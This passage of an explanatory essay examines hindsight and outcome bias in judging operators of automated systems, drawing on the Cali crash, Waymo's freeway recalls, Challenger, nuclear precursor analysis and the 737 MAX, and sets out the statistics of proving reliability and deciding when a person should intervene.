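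Professionals make the same error. In *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023) asked 60 pilots to evaluate other pilots' decisions about weather. In one scenario, which Dolan (2024) describes in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, a crew continued an approach although the radar showed heavy rain ahead. In one version the crew landed safely, and in the other they hit a downdraught and had to escape from it. Pilots rated the decision as worse and riskier when it ended badly, and those with more than 2,000 hours in command were as affected as the others. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, cite a study in which anaesthetists judged identical care substandard when the patient came to harm and acceptable when the outcome was neutral.

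### A precaution before and after the flood

Accident inquiries and courts often have to decide whether someone should have taken a precaution, and both biases can distort that judgement. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and an invented case about a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent. The instructions included this rule.

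Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any decision. Others heard almost the same evidence as jurors. They also heard that the city had decided against an operator, and that a barge had lodged under the bridge during the first winter and caused a flood. The jurors had to judge the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it decided.

Of the 25 committee members, 6 (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 26 jurors, 15 (58 per cent) found the city liable for not hiring the operator. The judge warned another 25 jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. This made almost no difference, as 14 of them (56 per cent) found the city liable.

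The evidence gave the city a reasonable defence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years. Even if the new bridge had caused a flood in each of those years, floods would have occurred in about 8 per cent of years, which is below the threshold. But a trial is also about blame, so the change of setting may have contributed to the difference. The students also decided alone, unlike real jurors, who deliberate together.

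### The warning sign

A person with neither bias can still misjudge a past decision by confusing two percentages. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90 per cent of runs that end in an accident and in 1 per cent of ordinary runs, and one run in 100,000 ends in an accident. Ten million runs would look like this:

| | Sign appeared | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No accident | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
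| All runs | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

An investigator studies the 100 accidents and finds the sign in 90 of them. An operator who sees the sign has to consider all 100,089 runs in which it appears. Only 90 of those, about one in 1,100, end in an accident.

If the operator supervises 1,000 runs a year, the sign will appear about ten times. On average, more than a century would pass before one of those signs came before an accident. The investigator sees only the sign that came before the accident, while the operator had already seen many that were harmless.

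The sign is still useful evidence, because an accident is 90 times more likely when it appears than on an average run. Whether a chance of one in 1,100 justifies stopping depends on the consequences of stopping and of an accident. But an investigator who says the sign was present in nine out of ten accidents has not shown that the operator should have expected one. That would require knowing how often the sign appeared when nothing went wrong, which organisations rarely record.

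### How accident reports build in the error

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 from Miami was descending towards Cali, which lies in a valley in Colombia. It was almost two hours late. The air traffic controller offered the pilots a straight-in approach to runway 19 instead of the longer one they had planned. They accepted, which meant they had to lose height quickly, find a different chart and reprogram the flight computer.

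The pilots wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart identified by the letter R. When one of them entered R in the computer, the first beacon on its list was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. He selected it, and the autopilot turned the aircraft left towards the mountains. They noticed after about a minute and turned back, but the aircraft was still descending. It hit a mountain, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

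In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) used the Colombian investigators' report on this crash to show how hindsight enters an accident report. Investigators usually work backwards from the outcome and find points where the crew could have avoided it. The Cali pilots could have refused the new runway, checked the beacon or stopped descending. Such findings can help prevent another accident, but they don't explain what the crew did. Working backwards makes the flight look like a series of wrong choices. But the pilots accepted the new runway in a four-second exchange in the middle of other work, and it may hardly have felt like a choice to them.

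Working backwards also encourages investigators to group scattered moments under one theme. The Colombian report described the crew as hurried, citing the captain's request to "keep the speed up in the descent" and the first officer's remark, ten minutes later, that they would have to "scramble to get down". Dekker objects that such fragments came from more than half an hour of flying and that each had its own context. He may be too strict here, because both remarks are about saving time. But an investigator who had started with another theme might have picked different remarks.

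Investigators also compare what a crew did with the written rules. The report noted that one pilot carried out the computer entry without checking it or getting the other pilot's approval, contrary to procedures. Dekker replies that practice and procedure differ on uneventful flights too. If crews skipped the check on 90 per cent of flights that crashed and 80 per cent of flights that landed safely, skipping it would do very little to explain why any one flight crashed. In PARC/CAST's data on go-arounds, nearly all crews exceeded some limit on flights that ended safely.

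The last of these habits is to assume that people noticed all the data available to them. After the crash, Boeing listed the indications that would have revealed the left turn, including a curved path on the map display, the angle of bank and the changing compass headings. But an instrument can show a turn while both pilots are busy with something else, and the list leaves out where the pilots were looking and what they thought the aircraft was doing. Woods and Cook use the term "local rationality" for their argument that people usually act sensibly given their own knowledge, goals and view of the situation.

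Such reports can also hinder learning. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who underestimate how much an event has taught them may find the past unsurprising and then be surprised often by later events. If the Cali accident looks avoidable by any competent crew, an airline may replace or retrain pilots but leave the ambiguous letter R in the database.

### Where the blame falls

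The courts in the Cali case also had to decide whether to judge the pilots by what they themselves had known during the flight. Under the international treaty then in force, the victims' families could recover more than a fixed sum only if they proved wilful misconduct. In 1997 a federal judge in Miami ruled without a trial that the pilots had committed it by continuing to descend at night after they knew they were off course. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 1999. It held that wilful misconduct depended on what the pilots themselves had known about the danger, and that a jury might find they had not realised how far off course they were. In 2000 a jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to American Airlines, 17 per cent to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8 per cent to Honeywell, which made the flight computer.

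The first ruling considered only the pilots' conduct, whereas the jury also considered the equipment the pilots had to use. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame stops at the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, even if they had little control over it, can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Two of her main cases are Three Mile Island and the Air France flight.

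Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people the tasks it cannot handle. A person is therefore often the last to act before an accident, and an investigator who works backwards reaches that person first. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often it does. In the Cali case, the jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the suppliers, but the airline's much larger share still rested mainly on what its pilots had done.

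### When the warning really was strong

An organisation that ignored a clear danger can also claim that the danger was clear only afterwards. In the worked example, this defence would fail if the same sign appeared in only one in 100,000 ordinary runs. Ten million runs would then include about 100 harmless signs and 90 that came before an accident. An operator who saw the sign would face a 47 per cent chance of an accident and could not reasonably dismiss it as routine. Boeing's alert before the Aloha accident was also a strong warning.

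Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose one operator in ten is careless, and careless operators have accidents ten times as often as careful ones. After an accident, the chance that the operator was careless rises from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. If carelessness made accidents only 10 per cent more common, the chance would rise to 11 per cent. Pelled's *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias* examines whether courts should use this kind of inference when they have imperfect information about the care someone took. It concludes that where precautions have little effect, the inference adds to the pressure on people to spend too much on them.

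This reasoning justifies opening an inquiry after an accident. But once investigators have the recordings and know what the operator saw and did, the fact that an accident happened adds little evidence of how careful that person was.

Judgments made before an accident can also be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, in which case the jurors' estimates could have been more accurate than the committee's. Dekker's approach has a related weakness. An investigator can explain why an action made sense to a crew without showing that it was reasonable, since almost any careless act makes sense to the person who commits it.

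### A fair test of a past decision

Judging an operator's decision fairly means considering what the operator knew at the time, what else that information could have meant, and what a competent peer would have done without knowing the outcome.

To establish what the operator knew, investigators can list the information in the order it arrived, along with the operator's other tasks. For each warning, they need to find out how often it appeared in uneventful runs and what usually caused it. Finally, they can give the record, cut off at the moment of decision, to several people who do the same job. They should also give these people records of runs that ended safely, because someone who sees only one case will guess that it ended badly.

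The peers also need a realistic amount of time to decide. After the landing on the Hudson, investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. When the pilots turned back immediately, which no real crew could have known to do, about half the attempts to reach a runway succeeded. An attempt that began 35 seconds later, to allow time to understand the problem and choose, ended in a crash.

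If most peers would have made the same decision, blaming the individual is probably unfair, but the decision may still have been bad. A whole profession can share a dangerous habit, and responsibility then lies more with the people who train operators, write the rules and design the equipment.

At Cali, the pilots' choice of beacon is easier to defend under this test than their continued descent. They knew that their chart marked Rozo with an R, and they had no obvious reason to suspect that the computer would offer a beacon near Bogotá. Other crews in a hurry could easily have made the same entry, although a crew that followed the procedure would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. When the pilots continued the descent, they knew that the aircraft had turned the wrong way, that it was dark and that there were mountains on both sides of the valley. They may have believed they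 were still close enough to their route to be safe, as the appeals court recognised. But even without knowing about the crash, many of their peers would probably have stopped descending until they were sure where they were.

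## How much can testing and experience reveal before an accident?

Before an accident, the people responsible for an automated system have only its record so far to judge it by, which may be many thousands of hours without a problem. Statisticians can calculate how much such a record proves, and it is usually less than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers run an automated controller n times and it never fails. If every run has the same chance p of failing, and the runs do not affect one another, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can work out how large p could be and still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

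1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Therefore n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Testers who see no failures in 300 runs can state with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails less than once in 100 runs, a calculation based on what statisticians call the rule of three. This means that a controller with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The testers cannot conclude that there is a 95 per cent chance the rate is below one in 100, because that also depends on how reliable the controller was likely to be before the test.

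The rule also works for hours and miles. Aviation regulators generally want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than once per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand units running nonstop about 340 years.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. An event that had never occurred in that distance could still occur once every 90 million miles. A fleet that drove 5 million miles a week would then encounter it about three times a year.

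Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

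### Attempts to shorten the test

Engineers have looked for ways to prove high reliability with less testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined the main candidates. The target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

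One possible shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On the trend they fitted, each further repair would cut the failure rate to about a quarter. If the program handled ten inputs a second, it would have to fail on no more than about three inputs in a thousand trillion, and on this trend it would reach that rate after 23 repairs.

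The rarer a fault is, the longer testers have to wait for it to appear. In one program, finding the 23rd fault alone would take an estimated 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Testers can sometimes run inputs faster than they would arrive in service. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, this cuts the million years to 1.3 years. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testers save no time.

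Another possibility is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish independence without testing for joint failures at that rate. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported evidence against independence in 1986, from an experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

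### What earlier knowledge can add

Engineers know more about a system than its test results show. Bayesian methods let them combine what they believed before a test with what the test showed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also published in 1993, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much these methods could help.

An assessor who starts with no preference among the possible failure rates, and then sees a system run for t hours without a failure, would put the chance of another s hours without one at t / (t + s). On this estimate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of lasting another ten. To put the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight at one in a billion, the assessor would need about 10 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is over a million years.

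An assessor can reach the same figure with much less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the system is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds for such a belief, including models of the system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these with testing would justify stronger claims, but not claims of ultra-high reliability.

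In later Bayesian methods, assessors state their starting belief and assume the worst about everything else. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, including Littlewood, published an early version in 2011. Suppose, for example, that assessors are 90 per cent sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and it then completes a million runs without failing.

1. If the controller had a fault that appeared once in 100 runs, the test would almost certainly have revealed it. A fault that appeared once in a billion runs would probably have escaped, but it would seldom do harm. The worst case is in between, at about one in a million.
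2. A controller with a one-in-a-million fault would pass the test 37 per cent of the time. After the test, the chance that the fault exists therefore falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.
3. The chance of failure on the next run is at most 4 per cent of one in a million, or one in 25 million.

An assessor with no starting preference would put the chance at about one in a million. The improvement comes entirely from the initial 90 per cent confidence, which the assessors have to justify. They might be able to do so for a small program that shuts down a reactor when the temperature passes a limit, because mathematicians can prove that such a program meets its specification. Nobody could reasonably be 90 per cent sure that a driverless car has a correct response to everything on public roads.

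In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of software reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". Industry has partly accepted this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

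A system can be reliable even when nobody can prove it. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) recalled that Littlewood had asked in the 1980s how Airbus could claim that its electronic flight controls met a one-in-a-billion requirement. Yet Strigini pointed out that scheduled airlines have been remarkably safe. The controls may have been about as reliable as Airbus claimed, even though nobody could have proved it when the aircraft entered service.

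### When the future differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the system will meet the same conditions in service as in the test. Tests are especially likely to miss situations the designers did not foresee, because testers choose conditions using much the same knowledge as the designers. Boeing's engineers learned little about an old fuselage with corroded joints from running 150,000 pressurisation cycles on a new, dry one.

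Suppose a driverless car mishandles one flooded road in ten. In the city where its makers test it, a car meets a flooded road once in 50 million miles, so it fails once in 500 million miles. A test of 100 million miles will probably show no failures. If so, by the rule of three, the makers can be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in 33 million miles. They then start a service in a wetter city, where a car meets a flooded road once in a million miles. There it fails once in 10 million miles, more than three times the upper limit they calculated, even though the software is unchanged and their arithmetic was correct.

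A software change can have the same effect in a familiar city. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With this software, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

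Waymo described the fault to America's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature for avoiding obstruction already existed, but the faulty behaviour appeared only with the August release. The millions of miles Waymo's cars had driven with earlier software were therefore no evidence that the feature was safe in combination with the new software. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company had widely deployed the release.

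Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November and reported no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the correction was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Because every repair changes the system slightly, its makers have to decide how much of the earlier record still applies.

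### Near misses that reassure

Accidents are too rare for an organisation to learn much from them in time, so safety engineers also study precursors, which are events that involve some of the steps that lead to an accident but cause no serious harm. A near miss is a precursor in which luck or the last remaining defence prevented the harm.

A near miss ends without an accident, but it can also show that dangerous situations arise more often than designers expected. Suppose the designers of a driverless car expect it to enter a closed lane once in a million hours, and expect one in ten of these incursions to end in a collision, or one collision in 10 million hours. In its first 100,000 hours, the car enters closed lanes five times without hitting anything, which is 50 times the expected rate of incursions.

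Five incursions have caused no harm, but the new estimate is one collision in 300,000 hours, 33 times worse than the designers' figure. Incursions have turned out to happen every 20,000 hours, and the harmless outcomes might reasonably lower the chance that an incursion leads to a collision from one in ten to one in 15. Someone who thinks only about what happened after each incursion will feel safer, even though the record as a whole is alarming.

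Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people tend to draw the reassuring conclusion. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess a spacecraft project manager who had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the same problem destroyed the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

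This is partly outcome bias, since the manager's decisions were identical in all three versions. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the same risk again. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that a near miss made people feel safer if they saw it as a disaster avoided, but could make them more careful if the description drew attention to how close it had come to disaster.

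In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came, over several years, to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets. The boosters were built in sections, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but after some flights engineers found that it had eroded them. Each time, they analysed the damage, found a reason to think the safety margin was still sufficient, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next case of erosion against this more relaxed standard. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

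On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger launched in unusually cold weather. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching. People in the discussion looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights that had seal damage, and they saw no clear pattern because damage had occurred on both warm and cool days. The presidential commission later included the flights without damage and found that seals had been damaged on four of 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on all three launches below that.

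The engineers could have made the commission's comparison before the launch. The commission had the advantage of knowing which variable to examine, but the engineers had already raised the question of temperature and had the records of the undamaged flights.

### Estimating accident risk from precursors

Nuclear regulators use precursors more systematically, partly because the industry failed to learn from an earlier event. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, letting cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed another valve to stop the leak. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer later urged the company to send clearer instructions to all its customers. It had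 not done so by March 1979, when a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators made the same mistake. They took over two hours to block the leak, and about half the core melted.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now analyses such events in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take what went wrong as given, then calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair, but the other generator starts and the plant is unharmed. If that generator fails to start 3 per cent of the time, and in 10 per cent of those cases operators fail to restore power before the batteries run out, the chance of core damage was 0.03 × 0.10, or three in 1,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least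 one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

Analysts can estimate a rough accident rate without waiting for accidents by adding up these chances for every precursor in a period and dividing by the reactors' combined years of operation. The programme's first report, by Minarick and Kukielka in 1982, covered 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This was at least 30 times higher than the estimate in a major 1975 study, which had calculated from the designs that there would be about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. An industry institute reworked the 1982 figures and got a much lower rate, which shows how much the estimate depends on how likely analysts think the remaining defences are to fail.

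Precursor analysis also depends on someone noticing the precursor. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC later estimated the increase in the chance of core damage at six in 1,000, which made this one of the most serious precursors on record. The corrosion had been growing for years, but analysts could include it only after the workers had found it.

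### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. Its difficulties with construction zones there are a well-documented example of problems that can precede an accident. Most of the detailed record is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA.

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. On 19 April five more did the same. A company safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo explained that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. The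 committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. Because the company owns the cars, the recall was mainly a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote assistance staff, who respond to requests from the cars and guide them, do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

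Installation began on 16 June, and freeway driving gradually resumed from 25 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public rides returned on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Gizmodo quoted a company statement that the service would include "areas with construction".

The incursions then resumed. The company recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

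California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said the new incidents had happened after Waymo took corrective action over similar ones in May, according to *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News). Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. By the end of the month, it had no final remedy other than keeping the cars off freeways.

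Waymo did much of what safety engineers recommend. It treated harmless events as warnings, restricted driving within a day or so of each cluster, and changed the software before anyone was hurt. It had reacted even faster on 20 April, when an empty car detected deep water on a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove on into it. That same day, the company restricted driving where such floods were likely, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

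Both corrections proved too narrow. In May Waymo paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. On the freeways, the April cars did not obey signs on a ramp, the May cars drove between cones, and the November car encountered a closure formed by moving police vehicles. A person would recognise all three as a closed road, but software that handles one may fail at another. Waymo attributed the autumn incursions to "unusual circumstances", and its public explanations do not establish whether they had the same cause as the earlier ones.

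### How much did the clean months prove?

Waymo listed no closed-lane incidents in the fourteen weeks between 25 June, when freeway driving resumed, and 1 October. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other information would have given the new software only an even chance of going another fourteen weeks without one. The odds were probably worse, because Waymo did more freeway driving as public rides returned city by city.

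The incidents also clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. All the cars have similar software, so if one mishandles a layout, the next is likely to mishandle it too. This breaks the rule of three's assumption that trials are independent. A thousand cars passing the same set of cones correctly may prove little more than one car doing so. Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The number of different layouts would have been more informative.

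The absence of collisions is weak reassurance too. After 11 incursions in the autumn without a collision, the chance of one per incursion could still be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the incursions were independent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 27 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

California requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars return to the freeways. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 closures without an error. The closures would have to vary as much as real ones do, and somebody would still have to think of the variations.

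### Fewer injuries and an "imminent hazard"

Waymo's overall safety record is good, although California called its freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Through June 2026 Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about 1,020 such crashes instead of about 180, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain.

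The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had an 81 per cent lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The comparison is limited because half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers, and because the human average includes drunk and distracted people (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said the software changes so often that data from older miles are hard to interpret (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

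Waymo's good overall record is compatible with the freeway ban. The 82 per cent figure is not evidence about freeway construction zones, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Even if the benchmark included them, a serious danger that arises on very few miles could easily have little effect on an average over hundreds of millions. Ordinary crashes are frequent enough to count, and the counts are reassuring, but the incursions are better evidence than the crash rate of the risk to construction workers on a freeway at night.

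### The Boeing 737 MAX

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways by instructing its own fleet, and passengers could still travel on city streets. When a warning sign appeared in the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, the people who encountered it did not recognise what it meant.

The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle at which the wing met the air. Boeing recognised that MCAS might activate when it should not, but assumed that pilots would respond within seconds, as they would to other faults in the same controls. Boeing expected them to raise the nose with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut off the stabiliser's motor. It therefore did not treat such a failure as catastrophic.

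The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator without the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. In the real failure, the stall warning shook the control column and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

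On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut off the stabiliser's motor to stop this and flew on to Jakarta. They reported some of the symptoms, but not the continuous stall warning or that they had cut off the motor. The airline's engineers worked on the reported symptoms and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning another crew met the same fault, did not cut off the motor, and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

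The FAA issued an emergency order on 7 November that reminded pilots of the procedure. In an analysis dated 3 December, it estimated that without a software change the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 45 years. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its sensor had failed too. The pilots did switch off the stabiliser's motor, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash.

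At the average rate in the FAA's forecast, the chance of a crash within 132 days was about 12 per cent. But the forecast was for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, and airlines then had fewer than 400. For that smaller fleet, the chance was only about 1 per cent if the danger per flight was constant. The FAA had probably underestimated the danger, although the second crash could have been very bad luck. The estimate depended on how often the sensor would fail and how often crews would cope, and the FAA had little experience of either. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault on passenger flights, only one saved the aircraft.

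## When should a person step in?

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft at great cost to airlines, or waited for new software and accepted the risk of a second crash. An operator who suspects that an automated controller is about to do something dangerous faces a similar choice, often with only minutes or seconds to make it. Stepping in too rarely will let accidents happen, while stepping in too often will waste much of the benefit of automation and may also cause accidents.

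### Weighing an accident against a needless stop

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) treated decisions like this as a matter of expected value, the average result of a choice made many times. They wanted to help designers decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the chance of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

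Whether a person or a machine is better at detecting failures depends partly on how common failures are. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary runs, while a machine misses 5 per cent and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent. Each miss causes a loss of 1,000 units, and each false alarm a loss of 10. If one run in 1,000 contains a failure, the person's mistakes cause an average loss of 0.4 units per run and the machine's cause 0.55. If one run in 100 contains a failure, the person's average loss is 3.1 units and the machine's is 1.

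The same reasoning gives a rule for the moment when an operator must act or wait. Let p be the chance of an accident if the operator leaves the machine alone, and L the loss from that accident. Let s be the chance that stepping in prevents it, and C the loss from a needless intervention.

1. If the operator waits, the expected loss is p × L.
2. If the operator steps in, there is a chance of 1 − p that no accident was coming, and the intervention costs C for nothing. There is a chance p that an accident was coming, and the operator fails to prevent it with probability 1 − s. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C + p × (1 − s) × L.
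3. Stepping in is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to p > C / (C + sL).

Suppose an accident causes a loss of 1,000, a needless intervention causes a loss of 10, and stepping in prevents half of the accidents. The operator should then step in when the risk of an accident is above 10 / (10 + 500), or about 2 per cent. The warning sign in the earlier example appeared in 90 per cent of runs that ended in an accident and 1 per cent of ordinary runs, but the risk after seeing it was still only 0.09 per cent, so the operator should wait.

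Suppose a second sign appears that is as strong as the first and independent of it. In ten million runs, both signs would appear in 81 of the 100 runs heading for an accident and in about 1,000 of the others. The risk is then 81 in 1,081, or about 7.5 per cent, and the operator should step in.

| Evidence | Risk of an accident | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
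| One sign | 0.09% | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Two signs | 7.5% | 75 | 47 |
| Three signs | 88% | 879 | 441 |

If a needless intervention costs 500 instead of 10, perhaps because it shuts down a factory for a week, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Two signs would no longer be enough to justify stepping in, and the person would need a third.

Counting warning signs works only if the signs are independent. On the 737 MAX, one failed sensor set off the stall warning and also made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. A pilot who treated these as separate evidence of a stall would have counted the same error several times.

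### Correct decisions that end in accidents

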